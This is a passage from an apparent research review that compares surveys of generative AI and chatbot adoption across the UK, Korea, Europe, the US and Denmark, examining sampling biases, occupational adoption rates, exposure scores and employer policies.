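*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a third British survey, with a very different result. Of the 2,002 adults recruited through Prolific in December 2025, 92.7 percent had used a chatbot at least once. Prolific matched the sample to the population by age, gender and region but not by education, and 59 percent of the participants had a degree.

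The sample's excess of graduates cannot explain the result. Even if every graduate had used a chatbot, 82 percent of non-graduates must have done so too, so no reweighting by education could bring the total below 82 percent. The "ever used" wording explains some of the gap, but the gap in weekly use is similar. About 68 percent of the Prolific sample used chatbots at least weekly, compared with about 44 percent of adults in DSIT's survey. Most of the difference probably comes from who joins an online panel, and 89 percent of the Prolific participants rated their digital skills as good or very good.

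### Korean workers

Two Bank of Korea economists surveyed 5,512 employed people aged 15 to 64 between 19 May and 17 June 2025 for *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*. They drew the sample from a web panel and oversampled small occupations so that it would include enough workers such as farm workers and machine operators, then weighted the responses to restore the true mix of occupations. Of these workers, 63.5 percent had used generative AI for some purpose, 51.8 percent had used it for work, and 37.4 percent had used it for work in the past week.

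Raw differences by age or education partly reflect the jobs people hold, so the economists estimated the differences among workers who were alike in occupation, industry, income and other respects. Workers in their twenties were still 32 percentage points more likely to use generative AI than workers in their fifties. The difference was 23 points for workers in their thirties and 14 for those in their forties, while workers over 60 were about as likely to use it as those in their fifties.

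Two or three years of college made no clear difference to AI use compared with high school, but a four-year degree added 13 points, a master's 18 and a doctorate 33. Workers with less than high school also appeared more likely to use AI than high school graduates, but those estimates are very imprecise. High earners use generative AI more than low earners, but income had no effect after accounting for the other traits.

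About 57 percent of Korean workers have at least a four-year degree. Most users there would be graduates even if education made no difference to chatbot use, so a sample of Korean users that is two-thirds graduates is not obviously skewed.

### Age and kinds of use

In Eurostat's survey, the age gap in generative AI use varied by purpose. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus youth among top AI users as generative tools surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 44.2 percent of people aged 16 to 24 used it privately, compared with 25.1 percent of everyone aged 16 to 74. The figures for formal education were 39.3 and 9.4 percent, but those for work were nearly equal, at 15.8 and 15.1 percent, presumably because many people under 25 do not yet have a job. Studies of AI at work and studies of AI in private life therefore need samples of different ages.

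Eurostat's article states that over 50 percent of people aged 25 to 64 use generative AI for work. That must be a share of generative AI users, because the European Data Portal, using the same survey, puts work use at about a fifth of everyone in that age range.

Among people who used chatbots at least weekly, Enock and Margetts found that each additional ten years of age lowered the odds of all five kinds of use they studied by between 16 and 26 percent, with the largest drop for personal and emotional support. If 30 percent of weekly users aged 30 sought such support, a 26 percent drop in the odds per decade would leave about 15 percent at age 60. A degree raised the odds of using a chatbot for tasks such as writing or factual searches by 86 percent, and for planning by 45 percent, but made no detectable difference to emotional support, deep conversation or role-play. A sample with too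 many graduates should therefore distort a study of work tasks more than a study of companionship, while the wrong age mix would distort both.

*Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,906 Italian-speaking adults who volunteered between May and August 2025 after seeing the survey on social media, in newspapers or through friends. Older and less educated people were less likely to use chatbots. Among users, however, some training in AI was the main predictor of using chatbots to create content, learn or find ideas. Use for companionship or information seeking did not vary with competence.

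The Italian sample was self-selected, so it cannot show how common chatbot use is in Italy. Eighty percent of respondents had used a chatbot in the past 12 months, while Eurostat found that 20 percent of Italians had used generative AI in the past three months. The longer period can explain only a small part of the gap. Self-selection also flattened the age pattern, because even the older volunteers were mostly people interested in AI. Use was 92 percent at ages 18 to 34 and 61 percent at 65 and over, a ratio of 1.5.

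### Comparing the surveys

| Survey | Fieldwork | Sample | What counts as use | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurostat, EU | 2025, mostly second quarter | About 330,000 people aged 16–74 | Created content with generative AI, last 3 months | 33% |
| Tilastokeskus, Finland | 2026 | People aged 16–89 | Generative AI, last 3 months | 58% |
| DSIT, UK | November 2025 – March 2026 | 30,698 people aged 16+, random addresses | Any of three types of AI, last 3 months | 59% |
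| Ofcom, UK | September – November 2025 | 7,533 people aged 16+, panels and interviews | Uses AI tools such as ChatGPT | 54% |
| Enock and Margetts, UK | December 2025 | 2,002 adults on Prolific | Ever used a chatbot | 93% |
| *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Korea | May – June 2025 | 5,512 workers aged 15–64, web panel | Ever used generative AI | 64% |
| Savoldi and colleagues, Italy | May – August 2025 | 1,906 volunteers aged 18+ | Used a chatbot, last 12 months | 80% |

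Korea's 64 percent and the EU's 33 percent come from almost the same months, but they are not comparable. The Korean figure is the share of workers who have ever used generative AI, while the EU figure is the share of all people up to age 74 who used it recently. Use at work gives a fairer comparison. A fifth of Europeans aged 25 to 64 use generative AI for work, which is roughly 27 percent of workers if about three quarters of that age group have jobs. In Korea, 37 percent of workers had used it in the past week. The shorter period should lower the Korean figure, so Korean workers probably did use generative AI more, unless the web panel attracted workers unusually keen on AI.

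The European Central Bank surveys about 20,000 people in 11 countries. According to The Brussels Times' *AI makes its way into the office* (2026), the share of workers using AI grew from 26 percent in 2024 to 52 percent in 2026. Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026) reports from the same survey that 44 percent use AI at least weekly and 18 percent use it daily.

Question format can also create false differences between countries in why people avoid AI. Eurostat asked non-users for their one main reason, and 7 percent in the EU chose privacy. DSIT let people give several reasons, and 33 percent of British non-users who answered online included privacy. Pew asked about each reason in turn, and 54 percent of American non-users called privacy a major reason. Because the formats differ, these figures do not show that Americans worry more about privacy.

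### Middle-income countries

Enock and Margetts cite an estimate that 17.8 percent of the world's working-age population used generative AI by early 2026, mostly in middle- and high-income countries. Detailed surveys mainly cover high-income countries. Of the nine countries in the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), only Argentina is not a long-established rich country. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus among EU leaders in GenAI use* (2025) gives 2025 rates of 17.2 percent for Turkey and 18.6 percent for Serbia, which the World Bank then classed as upper-middle-income. These rates are close to Romania's, but national totals do not show the age or education of users.

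At Turkey's rate of use, a group can be at most almost six times as common among users as in the population, compared with three times at the EU's 33 percent. In Finland and Latvia, older people were much rarer among users in 2025 than after the 2026 rise. This suggests that users in Turkey and Serbia were more concentrated among the young than users in northern Europe, though only a survey with an age breakdown could confirm it.

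Many lower-income countries also have younger populations, so a sample of users that looks far too young by European standards could be accurate there. In the EU, people aged 16 to 24 are about 13 percent of those aged 16 to 74, and at 2025 usage rates they made up about a quarter of users. In a country where they were 25 percent of that age range, the same usage rates at each age would make them about 43 percent of users.

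Web surveys are less reliable in countries with limited internet access, because they leave out everyone who is offline. People who are online in these countries tend to be younger and better educated than those who are not, so a web sample would understate how much chatbot users differ from the general population.

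## Surveys of workers: which occupations use generative AI

General population surveys reach too few people in any one job to show which occupations use generative AI. Pew's 2026 survey included about 3,000 workers, and only a few of them would have been bank tellers or electricians. To get a larger sample, Bick and colleagues pool four rounds of the Real-Time Population Survey, from August 2025, November 2025, February 2026 and May 2026, which gives them 13,920 workers with known occupations.

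### How the survey identifies jobs and tasks

Economists have run the survey since 2020 and added questions on generative AI in August 2024. About 5,000 people answer each quarter. Many of the questions repeat those of the Current Population Survey, the monthly government survey used to calculate the official unemployment rate. The economists also weight the responses to match benchmarks from that survey.

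Computing, mathematics and statistics are the most overrepresented subjects among graduates in the sample. The weights do not adjust for subject of study, so the survey may overstate AI use somewhat.

To identify occupations, the survey asks people to type their job title into a box that suggests matches from more than 40,000 titles. About 40 percent of workers pick a suggestion. For the rest, a program uses their job title and industry to list the five most likely occupations to choose from. About 4 percent of all workers reject every option, and the researchers exclude them.

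Since August 2025 the survey has also asked about tasks. It takes them from O\*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation and how important each one is. Workers see the ten most important tasks for their occupation and tick the ones they perform, 4.7 on average. Those who use generative AI for their job then tick the tasks they regularly use it for. A task's adoption rate is the share of workers performing it who use AI for it.

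Because of its ten-task limit, the survey misses some minor uses. An engineer who uses a chatbot only to polish emails, for example, may find no matching task to tick. But the limit does not badly distort the overall picture of work, because the tasks that are common in the survey are also common when the researchers combine O\*NET with official employment figures (a correlation of 0.88).

### Growth since 2024

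Bick, Blandin and Deming's series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* gives the share of employed people who use generative AI for their job. Their companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, gives the share of people aged 18 to 64 who use it for any purpose.

| Round | Use for work, workers aged 18–64 | Any use, everyone aged 18–64 |
|---|---|---|
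| August 2024 | 33.3% | 44.6% |
| November 2024 | 31.0% | 46.3% |
| February 2025 | 32.7% | 48.0% |
| May 2025 | 35.1% | 51.9% |
| August 2025 | 37.4% | 54.5% |
| November 2025 | 40.7% | 55.9% |
| February 2026 | 43.4% | 57.9% |
| May 2026 | 45.2% | 61.8% |

Work use dipped once, in late 2024, and has since risen by about 2 or 3 points a quarter. The dip may be noise, since each round has roughly 3,700 workers, which gives a margin of error of at least 1.5 points. The overall rate fell by a point between May and August 2026, to 60.8 percent, and that may also be noise.

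About 74 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 have a job, and 45 percent of workers use generative AI for work. This means that about 34 of every 100 people in this age range use it for work, while 62 use it for any purpose. Since only a little more than half of working-age users use it for work, a study that recruits only people who use AI in their jobs leaves out nearly all the rest.

Average weekly hours of use among people who use generative AI for work have stayed flat since November 2024. Existing users may not have changed their habits, or newcomers who use it lightly may have offset heavier use by existing users.

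### Adoption by occupation and task

The table shows some of the highest and lowest rates from the four pooled rounds, in which about 42 percent of all workers used generative AI for work.

| Higher-adoption occupations | Rate | Lower-adoption occupations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and information research scientists | 87% | Stockers and order fillers | 15% |
| Information security analysts | 85% | Janitors and building cleaners | 14% |
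| Computer programmers | 81% | Fast food and counter workers | 11% |
| Public relations specialists | 80% | General maintenance and repair workers | 11% |
| Personal financial advisors | 80% | Licensed practical nurses | 10% |
| Chief executives | 80% | Receptionists and information clerks | 8% |
| Software developers | 79% | Animal caretakers | 5% |

The ten occupations with the highest rates of use are all in computing, management or business, and all are above 75 percent. The ten with the lowest rates are all below 15 percent, and most involve cleaning, food service, repair or care. Nurses and receptionists have low rates even though their jobs are not manual.

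The order within each column means little. The researchers include any occupation with at least 20 respondents, and a rate of 80 percent among 20 people has a margin of error of about 18 points. The broad ranking is more reliable, because occupations' rates in one survey round correlate at about 0.8 with their rates in another.

Generative AI use has grown much faster among managers than among workers overall. Bick and colleagues estimate that 49.6 percent of managers used it in the second quarter of 2025 and 71.9 percent a year later, a rise of 22 points, compared with 10 points for all workers. At these rates, managers' share of people who use generative AI at work is about 1.6 times their share of all workers.

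The tasks with the highest adoption rates are reading documents for technical information (61 percent), preparing research reports (61 percent) and designing integrated computer systems (59.5 percent). Ten tasks have a rate of zero, meaning that no respondent who did the task reported regularly using AI for it. These include driving trucks, collecting biological specimens from patients and presenting menus to customers. Some of the ten had only a few dozen respondents.

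Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow", meaning that most occupations have a substantial minority of users but few have nearly universal use. The next table groups workers by the adoption rate in their occupation. The last column gives an estimate of each group's share of the people who use AI at work, assuming that each occupation's adoption rate is at the midpoint of the ten-point band they report for it.

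| Adoption rate in the occupation | Share of workers | Estimated share of AI users at work |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 19% | 6% |
| 20–50% | 41% | 34% |
| 50–70% | 24% | 33% |
| Over 70% | 16% | 27% |

About 40 percent of people who use generative AI at work are in occupations where most workers do not use it. A study that recruits only programmers, marketers and others in heavy-use professions would miss nearly three quarters of the people who use it at work.

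Adoption is even lower for individual tasks. Only 2.8 percent of tasks have adoption rates above 50 percent, and none is above 70 percent. An occupation can have a higher rate than any of its tasks because its members use AI for different things. For example, ten colleagues might do the same two tasks, with six using AI for the first and five for the second, including three who use it for both. Eight of the ten are then users, although neither task has a rate above 60 percent.

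Computing jobs rank highest for AI use, but most AI use at work is not programming. In a Gallup survey from the second quarter of 2026, 51 percent of employees who used AI at work used it for writing and editing, 49 percent for search or research, and 16 percent for help with code (Kemp, 2026, *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*). Chatbot companies' own records show a different mix of tasks, partly because the companies usually do not know a user's occupation.

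### Exposure scores and actual use

Before surveys could show who used AI at work, economists tried to predict it with exposure scores, which estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could help with. The best known scores, by Eloundou and colleagues (2024), are based on whether a model with GPT-4's abilities could at least double a worker's productivity on each task. An occupation's score is the share of its tasks that meet this threshold. The three versions of the score make increasingly generous assumptions about what the technology can do.

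Bick and colleagues compare the scores with adoption rates in their survey. The most cautious version of the Eloundou scores explains 4.5 percent of the variation in adoption between occupations, the middle version 40 percent and the most generous 50 percent. Felten and colleagues' score (2021), which matches the skills an occupation needs with what AI systems have been shown to do, explains 53 percent. Webb's score (2020), based on the overlap between job tasks and patents, explains 23 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' score (2018), built for an earlier kind of machine learning, explains less than 1 percent.

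The better scores therefore capture about half of the differences between occupations. They also depend on the model that helps produce them. Yin and colleagues (2026), cited by Bick and colleagues, found that the Eloundou method gives notably different scores with newer models.

The researchers fitted a straight line relating the most generous Eloundou score to actual adoption, then looked for occupations far from it. Office and administrative jobs account for many of the largest errors.

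| Occupation | Predicted use | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 61% | 17% |
| Bank tellers | 52% | 18% |
| Data entry keyers | 56% | 27% |
| Customer service representatives | 61% | 30% |
| Insurance claims and policy clerks | 61% | 34% |

Bick and colleagues explain such gaps with a simple model in which a worker uses generative AI for a task only if the gain exceeds the cost:

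gain on the task > cost tied to the task + cost tied to the worker + cost specific to that worker doing that task

Exposure scores estimate how much a chatbot could help with a job's tasks, but they leave out the obstacles to using one. These obstacles may be large for receptionists and customer service agents. Their tasks often follow a fixed script, involve confidential records or have to meet compliance rules, so employers may forbid or discourage chatbots. The workers may also have had less training with software, or may gain little from finishing faster, since someone paid by the hour to cover a front desk cannot go home early.

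These explanations are plausible, but the survey did not collect workers' reasons. The scores may also be inaccurate for these jobs. Receptionists spend much of their day answering calls and dealing with visitors, and only 3.6 percent of workers who operate communications equipment use AI for it, compared with a predicted 27.5 percent. AI may also affect these jobs without the worker using it. If a clinic installs an automated telephone line, its receptionist may take fewer calls and still truthfully report not using generative AI.

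A second survey, reported in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026), also found that office and administrative staff use AI less than their exposure predicts, while managers use it more.

Occupations where use exceeds the prediction are harder to interpret. Among construction equipment operators, 61 percent use generative AI, against a predicted 20 percent. Among laundry and dry-cleaning workers, 49 percent do, against a predicted 21 percent. Bick and colleagues suggest that occupations with higher use than predicted tend to give workers more autonomy. That fits chief executives, whose use also exceeds the prediction, much better than laundry workers. When hundreds of occupations are ranked by the size of the error, some with few respondents will reach the top by chance, and a laundry worker who takes online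 surveys may not be typical of the trade. The shortfall in clerical work is more convincing because it appears in several related jobs and in both surveys.

### Differences between workers in the same job

An occupation's adoption rate can be accurate and still be a poor guide to whether a particular worker uses AI. Bick and colleagues use the adjusted R-squared to measure how much of the variation in use a set of facts about workers explains. It is 0 when the facts don't help predict who uses AI and 1 when they predict it perfectly. The adjustment corrects for the tendency of R-squared to rise as categories are added, even if they don't help predict use.

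Occupation explains 17.6 percent of the variation between workers in whether they use generative AI at work. This is consistent with a large gap between programmers and cleaners. Suppose half of all workers were in jobs where 60 percent used AI and half in jobs where 20 percent did. Use would be three times as common in the first half, but the split would explain only about 17 percent of the variation, because 40 percent of the first half would not use AI and 20 percent of the second half would. The exposure scores explain only 8 or 9 percent.

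The researchers then examined what predicts whether a worker uses AI for a given task, based on 55,634 worker-task pairs from people who performed at least two tasks.

| Facts used to predict AI use for a task | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which task it is | 11.2% |
| Which task it is, plus age, sex, race and education | 12.7% |
| Which task it is, plus which worker it is | 44.0% |

The 11.2 percent in the first row means that AI suits some tasks better than others, but people doing the same task often make different choices about using it.

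Adding age, sex, race and education raises the figure by only 1.5 points, so these traits do little to distinguish users from non-users among workers who do the same task. Education and age still matter for adoption rates. In the December 2024 round of the survey by Hartley and colleagues, nearly half of workers with graduate degrees used generative AI at work, compared with roughly a fifth of those with a high school diploma or some college. Part of that gap arises because people with more schooling do different tasks, an effect the first row already includes. The survey also excludes people over 64, whose rates differ most from everyone else's.

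The last row uses a separate baseline for each worker, estimated from that worker's answers about all their tasks. The jump to 44 percent means some people use AI for many of their tasks, while others with similar work use it for few or none.

The baseline includes everything about a worker that stays the same from one task to the next, such as skill, curiosity, trust in the technology, occupation and the employer's rules. It probably also includes a tendency to tick many boxes in a questionnaire. The 44 percent therefore does not measure personality. Occupation can explain only part of the increase, though, because on its own it accounts for 11.1 percent of the variation in use across tasks, and much of that overlaps with the effect of the tasks themselves.

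Employers probably account for some of the rest. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, a web page updated as new results arrive, covers employees whose organisations have adopted AI. Those who strongly agree that their manager actively supports its use are 1.7 times as likely as others to use it at least a few times a week. The comparison does not show which came first, because managers may be more supportive where their staff already use AI.

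Of these results, the small gain from demographic traits matters most for research on AI users, because it shows that weighting on age, sex, race and education can do little to correct a sample with too many people who readily turn to AI.

### How experience spreads use

Differences between workers may last partly because using AI for one task makes it easier to use for others. Someone who has learned to write good prompts and spot bad answers can use those skills on the next task. Bick and colleagues tested this in three ways.

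The researchers first compared workers who had already been using generative AI six months earlier with more recent users. Among 6,565 people who used it for at least one task, the more experienced group used it for 0.43 more tasks, after adjustment for occupation, age, sex and the number of tasks performed. That is about 9 percent of the 4.7 tasks the average worker performs. As the researchers acknowledge, people who started early were probably keener to begin with, and would use AI for more tasks even if experience had no effect.

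The next test tries to remove the influence of a worker's enthusiasm for AI. For each worker and task, the researchers calculated how often other people use AI for that worker's other tasks. For example, an office manager whose job happens to include data analysis has a task for which many people use AI, whatever the manager thinks of the technology. If that manager is also more likely than other office managers to use AI for scheduling, using it for data analysis may have led to this. With this method, a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of a worker's other tasks done with AI raises the chance of using it for the task in question by 5 to 7 percentage points.

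The estimate assumes that keen people do not end up with more tasks that suit AI. The researchers compared workers within broad occupational groups, where this assumption could fail, since a group such as computing includes both support staff and data scientists. When they compared workers within detailed occupations instead, the estimated effect of the same 10-point rise fell to 1.3 points, with a standard error of 3.4 points, so the effect could be zero or large. They regard this estimate as unreliable because people in the same detailed occupation do nearly the same tasks, which leaves too little variation. That is fair, but it also means the test cannot rule out that keen workers choose different jobs.

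The researchers also looked at whether use at work carries over to private life. People who used generative AI at work were 37 percentage points more likely to use it outside work than otherwise similar people who did not. The difference was 50 points, with a standard error of 13, when the researchers used only the part of work use that a person's mix of tasks predicts. This second estimate relies on the same assumption about keen workers and their tasks.

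Together, the tests make it likely that experience leads people to use chatbots for a wider range of tasks, though the size of the effect is uncertain. If so, long-time users will differ from newcomers in what they do with chatbots, as well as in their enthusiasm. A survey of today's users would then understate the range of tasks for which the same people will use AI in a year.

### Why surveys disagree about use at work

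Gallup reports higher use at work than the Real-Time Population Survey. Gallup surveys more than 20,000 employees at a time from its own panel, which it recruits by random sampling. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that 21 percent of workers used AI at least occasionally in 2023, when Gallup first asked. The table compares the two surveys' results since spring 2025.

| Quarter | Real-Time Population Survey | Gallup |
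|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 35% | 40% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 37% | 45% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 41% | 46% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 43% | 50% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 45% | 52% |

Gallup's first two figures come from Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*, and the next two come from Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (2026). By August 2026 the figure on Gallup's page had reached 53 percent.

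Gallup's rate is 5 to 8 percentage points higher than the Real-Time Population Survey's in every quarter, as the wording of the questions would lead us to expect. Gallup asks about AI, while the Real-Time Population Survey asks about generative AI, so only Gallup's figure includes workers who use only other kinds, such as software that forecasts demand. Gallup also counts anyone who uses AI at work "a few times a year or more". The other survey asks "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", and someone who tried it twice last winter may well say no.

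The samples also differ, but this should matter less. Gallup includes employees over 64, who probably lower its rate a little, and covers people who work for organisations, which may leave out many of the self-employed. Opt-in panels often attract people who are comfortable with technology, yet the opt-in survey here has the lower rate, so the difference in questions must outweigh any such effect.

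The two surveys' results are much closer for daily use. In November 2025, according to Allen, 12 percent of workers in the Real-Time Population Survey had used generative AI for work every day in the previous week. The Philadelphia Inquirer gives the same figure for daily use in Gallup's survey that autumn. Gallup's definition is wider, so the match is partly luck, but it suggests that the surveys differ mainly in their counts of occasional users. By August 2026, Gallup put daily use at 16 percent and use at least a few times a week at 32 percent.

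Surveys define weekly use differently, so their figures are easy to misread. In November 2025, 35 percent of workers in the Real-Time Population Survey had used generative AI for work at least once in the previous week, up from the 27 percent that Bick and colleagues reported for late 2024. Gallup classed about a quarter of employees at the time as "frequent" users, meaning they used AI several times a week. Someone who uses a chatbot for work only on Fridays counts in the first figure but not in the second.

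Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* notes that work use has decreased in Hartley and colleagues' survey but continued to grow in Gallup's and in the Real-Time Population Survey. Futurism (2025) reported a fall from 46 percent in June 2025 to 37 percent in September in a Stanford economist's series, evidently Hartley and colleagues'. Over roughly the same months, Gallup's rate rose from 40 to 45 percent.

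Hartley and colleagues surveyed 25,146 people in six rounds between December 2024 and March 2026, about 4,200 in each. With samples that large, chance would rarely produce a fall of 9 points. The researchers suggest that interest was levelling off, citing a decline in Google searches for ChatGPT and Gemini. The decline in searches is weak evidence about use at work, because people seldom need to search for a tool they open every day.

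A change in who answered is a more likely explanation. The researchers drew their sample at random, but only from people who had signed up with Dynata, a commercial survey company. Their weights adjust for age, sex, race and two levels of education, but not for occupation. Because adoption rates run from 5 percent in some jobs to 87 percent in others, a shift in the mix of jobs between rounds would look like a change in AI use. For example, if people in jobs with a 25 percent rate replaced 10 percent of the sample who were in jobs with a 75 percent rate, measured use would fall by 5 points even if nobody had changed their behaviour.

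The figures from which work use seemed to fall may also have been too high. An earlier version of the paper, quoted by the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2025), put work use at 43.2 percent in spring 2025. The July 2026 version puts it at about 30 percent at the end of the first quarter of 2025 and in the mid-to-high 30s for the rest of that year.

The survey's rate may also be lower because its questionnaire ends the interview for anyone who has not heard of generative AI and counts that person as a non-user. In an August 2025 experiment, Bick, Blandin and Deming found that this kind of screening lowers reported use. The survey's estimate of daily use is still close to those of the other surveys. Allen reports that 33 percent of its work users used generative AI daily in December 2025. With work use at a rate in the mid-to-high 30s percent, that is about 12 percent of all workers.

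## Surveys linked to government registers in Denmark and Germany

When surveys of workers disagree, researchers often cannot tell whether behaviour changed or different people answered, because they know almost nothing about those who did not reply. Economists in Denmark and Germany have partly solved this problem by linking survey answers to register data, the government's records on each resident's job, pay and education. The Danish tax authorities have compiled monthly records of every employee's earnings, hours, occupation and industry since 2008.

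Linking surveys to government registers lets researchers compare the people who answered with those who did not. Researchers can also look up what chatbot users earned before ChatGPT existed instead of asking them to remember. Registers do not record chatbot use, so the survey still has to ask about it.

### The Danish survey of 2023–24

Humlum and Vestergaard used the registers to choose whom to survey for *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*. With Statistics Denmark, the national statistical office, they invited 100,000 workers between November 2023 and January 2024 through the digital mailbox that every Dane has. The workers came from 11 occupations: teachers, journalists, office clerks, accountants, lawyers and other legal staff, financial advisers, software developers, and specialists in marketing, human resources, IT support and customer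 service. ChatGPT could halve the time needed for at least one task in each of these jobs, according to the exposure method of Eloundou and colleagues. The results therefore cover jobs where chatbots looked useful, and exclude builders, nurses and shop workers.

In *The Adoption of ChatGPT*, an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) report that 29.2 percent of those invited responded. Of these, 86.4 percent still worked in one of the 11 occupations, and 72.1 percent of that group finished the questionnaire. This left about 18,000 people, or 18 percent of those invited.

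The people who answered closely resembled the whole workforce of these occupations in age, gender, experience, earnings and wealth. To look for differences that no register records, the economists offered some randomly chosen workers a larger prize for taking part, which persuaded more people to answer. If reluctant people used ChatGPT less, these extra respondents should have lowered the measured rate of use, but their answers did not differ systematically from the others'. People who would not answer even for a larger prize may still be different.

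About 55 percent of the respondents had used ChatGPT at some point, and 41 percent had used it for work. In the previous two weeks, 34 percent had used it for any purpose. Use for work ranged from 65 percent of marketing professionals to 12 percent of financial advisers. These rates are from the first year or so after ChatGPT's release and cover only ChatGPT, which then received 80 to 90 percent of web traffic to chatbots.

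### Differences within occupations

Among workers in the same occupation, each additional year of age was associated with a 0.7-percentage-point lower chance of having used ChatGPT for work, and each additional year of experience in the occupation with a further 0.6-point lower chance. A 50-year-old was thus about 14 points less likely to have used it for work than a 30-year-old with the same experience. For use of any kind, the difference was 1.0 point per year of age.

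Users had earned slightly more than non-users in 2022, before chatbots could have affected anyone's pay. Workers who earned twice as much were only 1.5 percentage points more likely to be users, but the difference was nearly 6 points among workers of the same age, gender, experience and wealth. The difference is much smaller without these controls because younger workers earn less and use ChatGPT more.

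Within these occupations, neither years of education nor high school grades predicted who used ChatGPT for work. The large education gaps in population surveys may therefore arise mainly because schooling affects which jobs people get. The Korean economists did find clearly higher use among graduates than among other workers in similar jobs, but their sample covered the whole workforce, and workers within a single Danish occupation, such as teaching, probably differ less in schooling.

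Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used ChatGPT for work. The gap was 14 points among workers who also had similar age, experience, earnings and wealth, and 12 points among colleagues at the same workplace with the same mix of tasks. Women expected about the same time savings as men but were less sure of their estimates. Adjusting for that uncertainty reduced the gap only from 11.8 to 10.4 points.

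In an occupation with equal numbers of men and women, a 16-point gap around an average of 41 percent would mean that about 40 percent of users were women. Gender would still explain less than 3 percent of the variation in who used ChatGPT, because about half the men did not use it and a third of the women did. This is consistent with the American finding that age, sex, race and education add little to predictions of whether a particular worker uses AI for a task.

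The Danish gender gap in chatbot use is probably larger than the gap in the workforce as a whole, because Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed only occupations exposed to AI. *From Exposure to Adoption*, which covers 35 European countries, found that the difference between men and women was concentrated in the most exposed occupations.

### Telling workers what experts think

The survey also contained an experiment on whether people avoid ChatGPT because they underestimate it. It ran as follows:

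1. Each worker saw six typical tasks from their occupation and judged whether ChatGPT could halve the time an average worker needs for each, at equal quality.
2. A randomly chosen treatment group then saw expert ratings beside their own, with a sentence or two of explanation for each task. The control group saw only a summary of its own answers.
3. Both groups estimated ChatGPT's time savings for themselves and said whether they intended to use it in the next two weeks.
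4. Two weeks later, a follow-up survey asked what they had actually done.

The "expert" ratings came from a language model that followed Eloundou and colleagues' criteria. Humlum and Vestergaard rated the 66 tasks independently, agreed with the model on all of them, and checked the results with Danish industry specialists.

Before seeing the experts' ratings, workers thought that ChatGPT could halve the time for about 37 percent of their tasks. Seeing the ratings narrowed the gap between workers' beliefs and the experts' by 15 percent, and more than half of that change remained two weeks later. Women's beliefs moved more than men's at first (22 percent compared with 9 percent), but most of the women's change faded. Workers who saw the ratings were no more likely than other workers to use ChatGPT in the following two weeks.

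The experiment makes it unlikely that information alone would greatly increase use, but it does not rule out a small effect. It changed beliefs only modestly, and beliefs predict use only weakly. From the correlation between the two, Humlum and Vestergaard could expect use to change by about 3 percent of the original distance from the experts. The standard error of their estimate was nearly 4 percent, too large to detect an effect of that size.

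### Why workers held back

Workers intended to use ChatGPT within two weeks in only about 23 percent of the cases where they believed it could halve the time a task took. Among workers who had never tried it, the figure was 3.3 percent.

When Humlum and Vestergaard asked these workers why, 42 percent said they needed training and 36 percent said their employer restricted use, while fewer than 9 percent feared losing their job or becoming dependent on the technology. Employer restrictions were most common in occupations that handle sensitive information. Women more often cited a need for training, and men more often cited restrictions and confidentiality.

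Workers' reports that they need training may partly reflect reluctance to try ChatGPT. Those who had already used it mentioned the need for training 28 percent less often. Women reported the need more often than men, but men were more likely to sign up for an information sheet on using ChatGPT in their job. Reports about employers' rules are easier to check, because researchers can ask colleagues at the same workplace, as the next survey did.

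### Employer encouragement in late 2024

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*) ran a second survey in November and December 2024, covering the same occupations, with about 25,000 complete responses from 7,000 workplaces. The share who had used ChatGPT for work rose from 39.8 to 49.1 percent, and the gender gap narrowed from 15.9 to 12.3 percentage points.

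This survey covered employers' policies on chatbot use and all AI chatbots, including versions companies had customised for their staff. About 43 percent of workers said their employer encouraged chatbot use, 21 percent said it allowed it and 6 percent said it prohibited it. Among workers whose employers encouraged use, 83 percent had used a chatbot for work, compared with 47 percent of those whose employers did not encourage it. Daily use was 21 percent with encouragement and 8 percent without it.

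The gaps between groups were also smaller in workplaces that encouraged use. The gender gap was 5 percentage points instead of 12, and the age gap was about 40 percent smaller. Where employers banned use, it fell to about a third of its usual rate, but the gender gap shrank by only about 20 percent, so men were even more overrepresented among the remaining users. A study that recruits through companies that encourage AI use will therefore find a more balanced mix of men and women than one that recruits users from any workplace. This may not hold for daily users, because encouragement without training seems to widen the gender gap in frequent use.

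In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) separate encouragement from the provision of a company chatbot and from staff training. The table shows the share of otherwise similar workers who had used a chatbot for work.

| What the employer did | Had used a chatbot for work |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 41% |
| Provided a company chatbot only | 57% |
| Provided training only | 69% |
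| Encouraged use only | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

The 41 percent is lower than the earlier 47 percent because workplaces that did not encourage use sometimes still offered a chatbot or training.

These figures come from comparing workplaces, and the policies were not assigned at random. A manager may encourage chatbots because the staff already use them, and keen users may be more likely to notice that a policy exists. To address the second problem, the economists also measured each employer's policy from co-workers' reports, and the pattern held. It also held when they compared firms of similar age, size and productivity, and workers with similar tasks. Those firm characteristics explain only 1.3 percent of the differences in encouragement within occupations, so similar firms often chose different policies. These checks don't rule out causes missing from the records, such as an enthusiastic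 team that persuaded its boss.

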